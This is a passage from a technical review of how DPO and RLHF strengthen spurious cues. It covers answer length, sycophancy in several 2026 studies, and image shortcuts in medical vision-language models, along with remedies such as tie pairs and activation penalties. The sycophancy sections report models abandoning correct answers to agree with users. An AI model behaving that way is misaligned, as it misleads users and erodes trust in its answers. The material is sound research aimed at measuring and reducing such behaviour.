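The vector μ measures how much more of each feature the preferred answers have on average. The diagonal of Σ measures how much the two answers in a pair typically differ in each feature, and the off-diagonal entries measure whether differences in one feature tend to occur with differences in another.

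For a worked example, take one causal feature (accuracy) and one spurious feature (length), in that order, with β = 1, μ = (0.08, 0.06), and a Σ with ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Then

$$\tilde{\theta} = 2 \cdot \frac{1}{0.75}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.08\\ 0.06\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.133\\ 0.053\end{pmatrix}$$

DPO raises the weight on accuracy by 0.133 and the weight on length by 0.053. With these weights, the typical margin is about 0.17, which is small enough for the approximation in step 2.

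### Mean bias and correlation leakage

With two features, a diagonal of ones and a correlation term ρ, the change in the spurious weight is

$$\tilde{\theta}_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

where μ_c and μ_s are the causal and spurious parts of μ. Moya and colleagues call the part that contains μ_s mean bias. It arises because preferred answers are longer on average, and it contributes +0.160 in the example. The part with ρ is correlation leakage, which arises because length and accuracy go together, and it contributes −0.107.

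Here the correlation between length and accuracy reduces the weight on length, although the word "leakage" suggests that it would always increase it. If longer answers tend to be more accurate, part of their advantage comes from accuracy, and the formula assigns that part to the causal weight. If preferred answers were more accurate than rejected ones but no longer on average (μ_s = 0), the length weight would change by −0.107, and the model would learn to favour shorter answers at a given level of accuracy.

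The two parts cancel when μ_s = ρμ_c, which in the example is when μ_s is 0.04. This is an important exception to the statement by Moya and colleagues that either mean bias or a correlation generically gives a nonzero spurious change. It occurs when people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on the listed causal features. DPO is then an ordinary logistic regression with the right variables, and it gives length no weight, however closely length accompanies accuracy. A cue gains weight only if it helps to predict the preferred answer beyond what the causal features already predict. That can happen because people like long answers for their own sake, or because the model measures accuracy poorly and length supplies some of the missing information. The drain in the invented hospital likewise supplied information where the lung was hard to read.

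### Movement from the reference model

The formula gives the change in weight, not the final weight. Whether reliance on a shortcut rises or falls depends on both the sign of that change and the reference model's weight, so the formula does not imply that DPO always amplifies a shortcut.

| Weight on length before DPO | Change | Weight after DPO | Reliance on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | +0.053 | 0.353 | Rises |
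| −0.300 | +0.053 | −0.247 | Falls |
| 0.300 | −0.053 | 0.247 | Falls |
| 0.020 | −0.053 | −0.033 | Rises, in the opposite direction |

The change in the last two rows is negative because μ_s is lowered to 0.02. Everything else in the example is the same. Preferred answers are still longer on average, but by less than their accuracy would predict.

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, gives a proof that DPO on biased data increases reliance on spurious cues. The proof relies on a negative gradient for the cue's weight, which means that each training step raises the weight. This is true of some datasets, but the gradient can change sign during training. With μ_s = 0.02, the first steps raise the weight on length because μ_s is positive. As the weight on accuracy grows, it accounts for more of the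 preferences, and the length weight ends 0.053 below its starting value.

### Why more data does not help, and how ties do

Both μ and Σ are averages over the distribution developers draw their pairs from. A hundred times as many pairs would reduce the sampling error about tenfold, but the estimates would still converge on a spurious change of 0.053. Moya and colleagues therefore split the performance loss in a new setting into an estimation error, which shrinks with more data, and an error from the shift between settings, which remains.

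The spurious weight does harm only if the cue's link to quality changes. In the example, the average margin for the preferred answer is 0.133 × 0.08 + 0.053 × 0.06, or about 0.0139. If preferred answers in a new setting are shorter by as much as they were longer before, the second term changes sign and the margin falls by 46%.

Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and to choose the "preferred" answer in each at random. Ties have an average difference of zero, so they add nothing to μ. They add only to the spurious part of Σ, which makes weight on spurious features more costly. If ties replace half of the pairs in the example and have a spurious variance of 1, the formula becomes

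$$\tilde{\theta} = 2\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.04\\ 0.03\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.149\\ 0.023\end{pmatrix}$$

The spurious change falls by more than half and the causal change rises slightly. When the link between length and quality reverses, the margin falls by 21% instead of 46%. Deleting half of the original pairs would not have changed either weight.

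Ties reduce movement away from the reference model, though, so they don't reduce the reliance that model already has. The DPO loss on a tie is lowest when the ratio of the two answers' probabilities matches the reference model's. If SFT has taught a model to favour long answers, ties during DPO tend to preserve that preference. They can even hinder an improvement. In the third row of the table above, DPO would lower the weight from 0.300 to 0.247, but only to 0.277 with half the data replaced by ties.

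Moya and colleagues tested training with ties on a small neural network, which has no explicit causal and spurious weights. When they reversed the spurious correlation, the network trained without ties chose the better answer only about 25% of the time, and more training data did not help. The network trained with ties chose it about 70% of the time.

They also trained a large language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the building's age, renovation year and lobby size, merely correlated with quality in the training data.

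| Test data | DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Correlation removed | 74% | 83% |
| Correlation reversed | 64% | 87% |

The model trained with ordinary DPO did worse as the correlation weakened and then reversed, as expected of a model that relies on the irrelevant details. The model trained with ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when there was none, which is the opposite of what any remaining reliance on those details would produce. Training may have overcorrected, or the two test sets may differ in difficulty. The experiment compares two versions of DPO, so it shows that ties help but not whether DPO had increased the model's reliance on these details.

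A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), calculates how much each tie changes spurious reliance. It starts from a model already trained with DPO and measures the margin m that the model gives one answer in the tie over the other. The strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is zero at m = 0 and about 15 times as large at m = 2 as at m = 0.1. Some ties can increase overall reliance, because DPO readjusts the other weights after the tie has changed one combination of them. Choosing ties with large margins, or with the largest estimated effect, reduced reliance about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties.

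### When a learned reward favours agreement

Sycophancy is the most studied text cue in preference training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the condition under which sycophancy increases. They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divided the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

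The best model under the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), the starting point for DPO in the first section. If the reference model agrees with probability p, the change in that probability is

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer has a reward of 0.5, every correcting answer has a reward of 0, and β = 1, then agreement rises to 29%. A model that never agrees stays that way whatever the reward, because the formula can only reweight answers the reference model already gives.

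When β is large, training changes the model only a little, and the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. With a smaller β, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 4. The average reward is then 1 for correcting answers and 0.4 for agreeing ones. If the model agrees 20% of the time before training, agreement falls to 19% with β = 10 but rises to 37% with β = 1. The same reward can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on how strongly developers optimise for it.

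A reward that favours agreement can come from the people who compare the answers, because they may find agreement more supportive or share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues show that if the reward model can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the average reward favours agreement when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. They suspect the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this.

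To see how common the problem is, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The average reward was higher for agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. Increasing the number of samples imitates stronger optimisation. Sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the direction of the change followed the measured reward within the same experiment. A separate comparison found more sycophancy in a model after RLHF than in its SFT version.

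A proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its level in the reference model. The correction is theoretical and would need a reliable way to detect agreement. It also applies only when the user's belief is false, so developers would have to know which users were wrong.

### Sycophancy from apparently neutral data

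Preference data can increase sycophancy even when they contain no visible examples of it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B, a language model with published training stages and data. They asked 1,000 general-knowledge questions that every model in the study answered correctly, objected to each answer with 11 different messages, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stayed about the same through the subsequent RLVR stage.

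In half of the DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote all the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic, but the answers in the data looked neutral. Only 4% of all the pairs had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. The model did not abandon a correct answer in any of those 11.

Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that DPO preferred the smaller model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. In the formula by Moya and colleagues, swapping every label reverses the sign of μ and leaves Σ unchanged, so the weights move in the opposite direction. The two effects need not be the same size, because small changes in the weights do not translate directly into rates of changed answers. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two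 models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the sycophancy rate after training.

Blank and colleagues also ran the control that the first section recommends, further SFT on the preferred answers alone. This raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so exposure to the larger model's answers cannot account for most of the effect. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

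Yet DPO does not always have this effect. The developers of Tülu-3-8B, another open model, used GPT to choose the better answer from a varied pool of models, and their DPO stage slightly lowered sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the sycophancy rate more than doubled from its SFT level. The starting model and the prompts were the same, so the source of the answers determined whether DPO raised or lowered sycophancy.

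### Sycophancy at each training stage

Studies disagree about whether sycophancy begins with preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to differences in what researchers measure. They tested 13 versions of language models from five families. Each family included a base model, trained only to continue text, and at least one version trained further.

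One experiment first measured a model's lead, the log-odds of its own answer over a particular alternative. It then added a sentence endorsing that alternative and measured the push, the amount by which the sentence reduced the lead. The answer can change to the alternative only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a push of 3 would change an answer with a lead of 2, but not one with a lead of 5. A model that changes fewer answers may therefore be just as sensitive to the user's opinion but more certain of its answers to begin with.

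The base models were already influenced by an opinion shown alongside the question, and they gave more weight to a professor's opinion than to an unreliable stranger's. The researchers made ten comparisons of this type on four datasets in each model family, and in 196 of 200 cases the more influential source was the same before and after further training. Further training made the models much more certain of their answers, so they changed fewer of them even where the opinion pushed them at least as strongly as before.

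The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. The base models mostly kept their answers when the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The further-trained versions gave up more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. When the user instead named a wrong option in the second turn, these versions adopted it for 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came with the question.

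This second behaviour was already present after SFT. In Tülu-3, the SFT version gave way most often and DPO reduced the tendency, consistent with the result from Blank and colleagues. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew at each stage, including DPO. Researchers who compared a base model with a finished assistant would attribute the effects of both SFT and DPO to preference training.

The EchoBench questions described in the previous section included a suggestion of the wrong option. A medical model could score highly on such a test because of pretraining alone. But Yao and colleagues did not use medical images, and their main tests used models with about seven to eight billion parameters that answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

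### Penalising sycophancy during DPO

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire tested whether a model could learn from the OLMo-3 preference data without becoming more sycophantic. A language model judge labelled less than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and flagged the rejected answer more often than the preferred one. Removing 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy probe had selected reduced the model's sycophancy only slightly.

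They then used the penalty from their chest drain experiment to limit how much DPO's margin between the preferred and rejected answers relied on a direction for sycophancy. They calculated this direction from the SFT model's activations with and without the behaviour. The version defined by the formula for ν in the chest drain experiment worked best, keeping sycophancy close to its SFT level and average accuracy on six benchmarks close to that of ordinary DPO. The method also worked for a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model.

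The comparison with a lower learning rate makes this result more convincing, because a model that learns less from the preference data also becomes less sycophantic but loses some of the benefit. Data filtering and changes to the reward did little better than a lower learning rate. The penalty reduced sycophancy without a similar loss of accuracy, so the preferences' effects on sycophancy and accuracy are at least partly separable.

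After training, a new probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly, and the original probe's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. The model therefore still encoded sycophancy but acted on it less. Several other versions of the penalty failed in this experiment, although they had worked on photographs. Every version requires someone to first suspect the behaviour and supply examples of it.

### SFT, DPO and KTO with planted cues

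In the experiment by Blank and colleagues, DPO increased reliance on an unwanted cue more than SFT did, but this is not a general rule. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared SFT, DPO and KTO, a preference method that can learn from single answers marked good or bad. They planted nine patterns in the training data, each in either 10% or 90% of the examples, and trained 162 models by using each method on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

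| Task | Example of a planted pattern | Most accurate method | Effect of raising the share to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Correct answers contain a date | SFT, often 0.40–0.48 against 0.30–0.34 | Large drop when every preferred answer was "no answer"; varied otherwise |
| Arithmetic problems | Correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | DPO and KTO | Mostly little change or a slight rise |
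| Instructions with constraints | Each sentence ends with a special word | None; accuracy was mostly low | Drop in the task with a three-word vocabulary |

Shuieh and colleagues suggest that SFT helps with passages because it trains the model to reproduce a whole correct answer, while comparing right and wrong solutions helps more with arithmetic. However, the most accurate method can still rely more on the cue than another method does. They report that SFT had the highest accuracy on most questions about passages, but also the sharper drops on this task as the cue became more common. A model that has learned the pattern can also include an irrelevant date in a correct answer. Accuracy would not reveal this, so measuring reliance would require counting the dates.

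All the models had also received instruction training from their developer before the experiment. The results therefore apply to further training of an existing assistant, and preferences it had already learned may have affected how it responded to each method.

### Applying the theory to medical images

The calculation by Moya and colleagues assumes fixed features and small margins, and neither assumption is safe for a medical VLM. Fine-tuning can change the features, as it did in the bird experiments, where the encoder moved the background to a new direction. Strong image cues can also produce large margins.

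The invented hospital shows the second problem. As the first section explained, the relevant feature there is the combination of a drain and an answer that asserts a pneumothorax. Of the 1,000 pairs, 80 favour this combination, 18 oppose it and the other 902 do not involve a drain. With β = 1, this feature considered alone has μ = 0.062 and Σ = 0.098, so the formula gives a change of 1.27. The exact solution is log(80/18), or 1.49. In DeGrave's COVID-19 data, where source and diagnosis always coincide, the error is unlimited, because the formula gives 2 for the source alone while the DPO loss keeps falling however large the weight becomes. If the calculation includes the disease as a second feature that always matches the source, Σ has no inverse and the formula has no unique solution.

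Moya and colleagues also assume that people's preferences would stay the same if only the spurious features changed. This is reasonable for the length of an answer, but harder to defend for a patient's age, which can be valid evidence. A radiologist who is unsure about the lung may likewise prefer the answer "pneumothorax" because the image shows a chest drain, and the preference data then directly favour answers based on the drain.

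Ties are also harder to construct for image cues than for style cues such as length. Two reports of different lengths can be equally good, but a chest drain can affect the comparison only if one answer asserts a pneumothorax and the other denies it, and normally only one of them is right. A tie would need an image that shows a drain but not whether there is a pneumothorax, for instance because the lung has been blacked out, and such images look unlike those in ordinary training. Pairs of radiographs with and without the drain would isolate the cue more directly, but standard DPO compares two answers to the same image.

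The theory of sycophancy applies more easily to medical questions, because the user's opinion is text there too. But its division of answers into agreeing and correcting is less clear in medicine, because a referring doctor's suspicion often contains information that the image lacks. The right response may be to give that suspicion some weight without accepting it.

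## Preference optimisation of medical vision-language models, before and after

The most direct way to test whether preference training strengthens an image shortcut is to measure a model's reliance on the cue before DPO, after DPO and after an equal amount of further SFT, as described in the first section. A non-exhaustive search found no study that does this for a drain, a hospital marker or a demographic trait.

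Most published studies compare benchmark scores before and after DPO. These scores can't replace the missing test of whether DPO changes a model's reliance on shortcuts, because a shortcut can raise them wherever the cue and the disease usually occur together. The closest evidence concerns a sentence in the prompt, the length and style of answers, and how closely a model attends to the relevant part of an image.

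### A sentence about an MRI scan

*Prompts Without Evidence* (Vu and Balloccu, 2026) measured the effect of a known cue before and after preference training, but the cue was text. VLMs had to decide from a person's written clinical record whether that person had major depression. Some prompts also stated that MRI data were available, without supplying any. Even a real scan would have helped little, because the best accuracy earlier researchers had reached on the same group of participants, using brain scans together with genetic and environmental risk factors, was 62%.

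The mention raised the F1 score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general VLM with about three billion parameters, from 0.153 with the record alone to 0.728. A false statement that functional MRI data were available raised the score to 0.702, whereas a sentence about the weather lowered it to 0.056. The mention made the model more likely to answer "depressed" for healthy participants as well as for patients, so part of the effect was a general shift towards that answer.

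The researchers then trained the model with mixed preference optimisation, a multimodal extension of DPO. They built 17,202 preference pairs from a different group of people, some of whom had cognitive decline. In each pair, the preferred answer was a correct one that a model had given from the record alone, and the rejected answer mentioned MRI findings or brain measurements.

| The model receives | F1 before | F1 after |
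|---|---|---|
| Record only | 0.153 | 0.459 |
| Record and mention of MRI | 0.728 | 0.496 |
| Record, mention, MRI picture and brain measurements | 0.723 | 0.477 |

The gain from the mention fell from 0.575 to 0.037, and the model stopped referring to MRI findings. Preference training can therefore greatly reduce a cue's influence when developers design the pairs to penalise it. But the resulting model diagnosed depression poorly. All three of its F1 scores after training were below 0.57, the score for labelling every participant depressed, with depression as the positive class.

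Vu and Balloccu offer two explanations and cannot decide between them. Training may have suppressed the behaviour that the mention triggered as well as the wording, or it may have suppressed only the wording, and the model lost a useful text signal. The study did not include a copy trained with SFT on the preferred answers alone, which would have helped show whether the contrast with rejected answers mattered. F1 also summarises many answers, so a model can have nearly the same F1 with and without the mention and still change its answer for many participants.

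### When the reference is the preferred answer

Developers usually take the existing reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one, rather than targeting a particular cue. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues examined what a model learns from such pairs through DPO. Reference answers in medical datasets are often short, while VLMs tend to give long explanations. After DPO, the model's answers were about as long as the references. The model also became better at ranking the preferred answer above the rejected one, but its medical accuracy hardly improved. This is the mean bias described in the previous section, with short answers as the spurious feature.

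The researchers also compared three ways of writing the pairs. In the first, they preferred the reference to the model's own answer. In the second, they wrote both answers in the short style of the references. In the third, they kept the model's own wording and changed only the clinically wrong words. The table gives the accuracy of HuatuoGPT-Vision on two collections of questions about radiology images. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no, and open questions need a free response.

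| Preference pairs | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.3% | 47.5% | 68.6% | 40.5% |
| Reference against the model's answer | 73.6% | 47.8% | 70.9% | 38.9% |
| Both in the reference's style | 80.8% | 52.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Both in the model's style | 79.4% | 55.4% | 71.7% | 39.5% |

With the usual pairs, accuracy on open questions stayed almost the same on SLAKE and fell slightly on VQA-RAD. Matching the style raised all four scores above those of the usual pairs. The loss function was the same for all three kinds of pair, so this is good evidence that the difference in style had limited the model's performance. Another possible reason is that the usual method rejects the model's own answer even when it is correct, and such a pair contains no clinical error to learn from.

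The last row of the table is identical to the DPO results in the paper's main comparison, so the DPO model there was evidently trained on style-matched pairs. On a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, DPO raised accuracy on closed questions from 76.6% to 82.4% on SLAKE and from 64.8% to 67.4% on VQA-RAD. Accuracy on open questions fell from 56.2% to 50.8% on SLAKE and from 40.0% to 38.9% on VQA-RAD. A model can answer closed questions from the text more easily than open ones, so gains only on closed questions are weak evidence that it uses the image better.

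Radiology reports show a similar pattern. In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) list the findings that differ between a model's report and the radiologist's. They have GPT-4o correct those findings in the model's report while keeping its phrasing, and use the corrected version as the preferred report. When they used the radiologist's original report instead, the trained model's reports shared slightly more words with the radiologists' reports but had lower clinical scores, though most of those scores were still a little better than before preference training.

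When GPT-4o rewrote the preferred reports without the list of differing findings, they matched the style of the model being trained but could contain wrong facts. Training on these reports lowered the model's F1 for 14 findings from 0.627 to 0.615.

### Reports that grow longer

Preference training can also lengthen answers. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sampled four reports per radiograph from CheXagent, a VLM for chest radiographs, and scored each against the radiologist's report using GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to compare clinical content. The highest-scoring report became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Developers can also use such metrics as rewards in GRPO, which the next section covers.

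The preferred reports were on average only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones. Yet when the researchers used GREEN to choose the DPO training settings, the average generated report grew from 55.8 to 140.2 words, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4. Most of the added text repeated earlier sentences or their content.

To penalise excess length, Hein and colleagues divided the GREEN score of any report longer than its reference by the ratio of the report's length to the reference's. A report with a GREEN score of 0.4 that was twice as long as its reference would score 0.2. Choosing the settings by this adjusted score reduced the average report length after DPO to 68.7 words.

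The length difference within the pairs did not predict how much the reports would grow. For a newer model, CheXagent-2, the preferred reports were 19.3% longer than the rejected ones, but DPO lengthened its reports only from 46.8 to 60.9 words, close to the radiologists' average. The formula in the previous section would explain this if CheXagent-2's longer reports were also correspondingly more accurate, because accuracy would then account for much of the preference. A single run on each model is not enough to establish that explanation.

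The trained models also reported more findings correctly. CheXagent's average F1 for findings, which the program CheXbert extracted from the reports, rose from 47.9 to 51.4 with pairs chosen by GREEN and to 53.7 with pairs chosen by BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity. CheXagent's average accuracy on six other tasks, such as identifying diseases and answering questions about images, stayed at 76.0%. DPO therefore did not improve its image reading in general, at least as those tasks measure it.

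The increase in F1 could come from better use of the lungs' appearance or of other features that accompany disease in this collection. CheXbert checks whether the report mentions the right findings, such as "pneumothorax" and "support devices", but not whether the model inferred the pneumothorax from the devices. GREEN scores also rose on radiographs from a second hospital, but clinicians there treat pneumothorax with drains too, so the same shortcut could explain that increase.

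### The words that gain probability

DPO compares whole answers, so a model can lower its loss by making any words in the preferred answer more likely. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues investigated whether the clinical words are the ones that become more likely. They compared DPO with MMedPO and their own method, FIRE-MPO. MMedPO, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, weights each pair by its clinical importance and also uses images with added noise. FIRE-MPO computes the preference loss only on the words that differ between the two answers.

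All three trained models scored the same radiologists' reports from the IU X-Ray collection and medically incorrect versions of them. A language tool marked the medical words. For each text, the researchers added up log(π_θ/π_ref) over these words, which measures how much more likely training had made them. They counted the model with the highest total as best on an original report and the model with the lowest total as best on an incorrect version, because training should make the medical words in incorrect versions less likely. They repeated the comparison for the remaining words.

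| Words compared | DPO ranked first | MMedPO ranked first | FIRE-MPO ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical words in correct reports | 14.0% | 27.0% | 59.0% |
| Medical words in incorrect reports | 16.5% | 25.1% | 58.4% |
| Other words in correct reports | 36.2% | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| Other words in incorrect reports | 34.8% | 33.6% | 31.6% |

Each row adds up to 100%, and a model would rank first in a third of the reports by chance. The 14.0% is the share of correct reports in which DPO ranked first of three on the medical words, not the share of DPO's reward that fell on those words. If the totals for every report were 2.0 for DPO, 2.1 for MMedPO and 2.2 for FIRE-MPO, FIRE-MPO would rank first in 100% of the reports despite the small differences.

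The rows for other words are a useful control, because a model that had simply moved further from the reference model would win on both kinds of words. FIRE-MPO won only on the medical ones. This is unsurprising, since its loss covers only the words that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The incorrect texts also came from the preference pairs that the researchers had built for FIRE-MPO, which may have favoured it.

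As with SFT, preference optimisation can make the medical words more probable whether the model relies on the lung or the drain. Scoring the same reports with another patient's radiograph would show how much of the increase depends on the image.

The researchers examined visual grounding separately, by measuring how much attention the model pays to the relevant region when it produces words for locations and attributes. Attention to that region fell in the later layers of both the original model and the DPO model, while FIRE-MPO maintained that attention better. The similar decline in the original and DPO models suggests that DPO neither improved nor damaged grounding, but attention, like a saliency map, cannot show which feature of a region the model uses. The researchers kept the vision encoder fixed and trained only the language part, so DPO could not have changed which image features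 the model extracts. Training the encoder as well might give a different result.

### A comparison with further supervised training

A model trained with DPO has also had more training than the original. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*. They drew 10,000 examples from the training data of each of two models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, and used the same examples for further SFT and for nine versions of DPO.

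On questions about images, SFT and every version of DPO improved on the original model. LLaVA-Med's average accuracy rose from 38.7% to 41.0% with SFT and to between 39.0% and 42.0% with DPO, depending on the version. HuatuoGPT-Vision's rose from 49.1% to 51.9% with SFT and to between 49.6% and 53.2% with DPO. Without the SFT control, these gains would have been attributed to preference training, although most of them require only more training.

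Two experts also checked captions and radiology reports from four versions of LLaVA-Med for misreadings of the image, with 40 images for each task. They called an error severe if it could seriously affect the diagnosis or later reasoning. The table shows their judgements beside the automatic scores. Completeness is the share of statements in the radiologist's report that also appear in the model's report.

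| LLaVA-Med | Accuracy on questions | Completeness of reports | Severe errors, captions | Severe errors, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.7% | 15.8% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Further SFT | 41.0% | 11.0% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| DPO, rejected answers with errors added by GPT-4o | 41.3% | 11.0% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| MMedPO | 40.1% | 10.8% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The preference objective seems to matter here. SFT on the same examples left the number of captions with severe errors almost unchanged, while ordinary DPO reduced it from 33 to 20 out of 40. The groups are small, but a difference this large between SFT and DPO is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues are less impressed, because the share of captions with minor errors rose from 7.5% to 30% and half of the captions still contained a severe error.

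Some of the improvement may come from vaguer writing. A report that mentions "the right lung" instead of "the right lower lobe" is less likely to contain a severe error. The experts found this lack of detail in 9 of the original model's 40 reports, 22 after DPO, 14 after MMedPO and 24 after SFT. However, reports after SFT were at least as vague as those after DPO and still had more severe errors, so vagueness cannot explain the whole difference. The study did not test any particular image cue, and a model could make fewer severe errors while relying just as much on the drain.

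### Invented comparisons with earlier scans

DPO's clearest success in reducing an unwanted behaviour comes from one of its first applications to medical VLMs. Radiologists often compare a radiograph with the patient's previous one, so their reports contain phrases such as "unchanged since the prior exam". A model trained on these reports but given only one image will produce the same phrases without any earlier scan to support them. In *Direct preference optimization for suppressing hallucinated prior exams in radiology report generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to discourage this, and the number of lines with invented comparisons fell by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8.

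The habit of comparing an image with an earlier scan is a text shortcut, because the model predicts the phrase from the usual wording of reports. It is much easier to measure than reliance on a chest drain. If the model has received no earlier scan, every such comparison is unsupported, so it is enough to count them before and after training. By contrast, a correct mention of "pneumothorax" may be based on evidence of the condition or only on the drain, and the text looks the same in both cases.

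Banerjee's result and the MRI experiment both suggest that DPO works well against behaviour that appears in the wording of the rejected answers. To use it against an image shortcut, developers would have to show the contrast between preferred and rejected behaviour in some other way.

### Pairs built around visual evidence

Several newer methods try to do this by changing the image as well as the answer.

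| Method | Second image | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| MMedPO | The same image with noise over the region of interest | The correct answer with the clear image more than with the noisy one |
| FIRE-MPO | The same image with noise over the lesion or organ in question | The correct answer with the clear image, the wrong one with the noisy image |
| Targeted pairs by Kim, Lee and colleagues | A similar image that differs in one attribute, such as the side of the disease | The correct answer with its own image |
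| DPO-Clin, the method of Hu and colleagues | Another patient's image that fits the wrong report | Whichever report fits the image |

MMedPO's image term has the same form as the DPO loss, but both fractions contain the correct answer y:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v',q)}\right)$$

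where v is the original image and v′ the noisy one. The text is identical on both sides, so its style cannot lower this term. The noise can, however. A model that learns to recognise noise and lower the probability of any answer will satisfy the objective without learning what a lesion looks like, just as a model trained on blurred lesions could learn that a blurred patch means "normal".

FIRE-MPO's term is harder to satisfy in this way because it reverses the order of two answers. If noise covers an opacity in the left lung, training makes "right lung" more likely relative to "left lung". This penalises a model that gives the correct answer from other cues. But the loss rewards a wrong answer, when the honest response to hidden evidence would be that the side is unclear. A model could also learn to recognise the noise and reverse its usual answer.

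The invented hospital gives a rough estimate of how the noisy images change DPO's weight on a drain. Suppose the noise hides the air but leaves the drain recognisable. In the original images, the preferred answer asserts a pneumothorax in 80 of the 98 pairs with a drain. The noisy images reverse the preference, so the preferred answer asserts one in only 18 of the 98. If both sets counted equally, the drain would no longer predict the preferred answer. But FIRE-MPO gives the noisy pairs a weight of 0.1, which makes the totals 81.8 for asserting a pneumothorax and 26 against. With β = 1 and no other features, DPO's weight on the drain would fall from 1.49 to log(81.8/26), or 1.15, so most of the incentive to rely on the drain would remain.

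The results of Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues are consistent with the images contributing little. FIRE-MPO averaged 69.3 on their three benchmarks when it used only the text pairs and 69.7 when it also used the noisy images. Using a term like MMedPO's instead lowered the average to 66.3. Most of FIRE-MPO's accuracy advantage over other methods therefore came from how it handles the text.

Kim, Lee and colleagues found something similar with their targeted pairs. They used GPT-4o to change one attribute of an answer, for example "right" to "left", and retrieved a real image that differed in the same attribute. Average accuracy on questions rose to 45.5% when only the text differed, 45.6% when only the image differed and 45.4% when both did. The best of the other versions of DPO reached 42.0%. Because contrasting the text alone worked about as well as the other two methods, it is unclear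 from the scores whether the model had learned to see left and right or had learned more about how these questions are usually answered. Testing the trained models without images would help to distinguish these explanations.

DPO-Clin comes closest to the opposite-label swap that other researchers use as a test. When a model's report is wrong for one patient, Hu and colleagues search the training set for patients whose reports contain exactly the findings the model described, then choose the one whose image looks most similar. Suppose the model wrongly reports a pneumothorax in a patient with a drain. The retrieved patient will have a pneumothorax and, if the images are similar, a drain as well. Training then prefers "no pneumothorax" for the first image and "pneumothorax" for the second, so the model cannot use the drain to decide which report to prefer. In the terms of the previous section,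 such a pair of comparisons, like a tie, adds nothing to the average difference in the drain feature but increases its variance.

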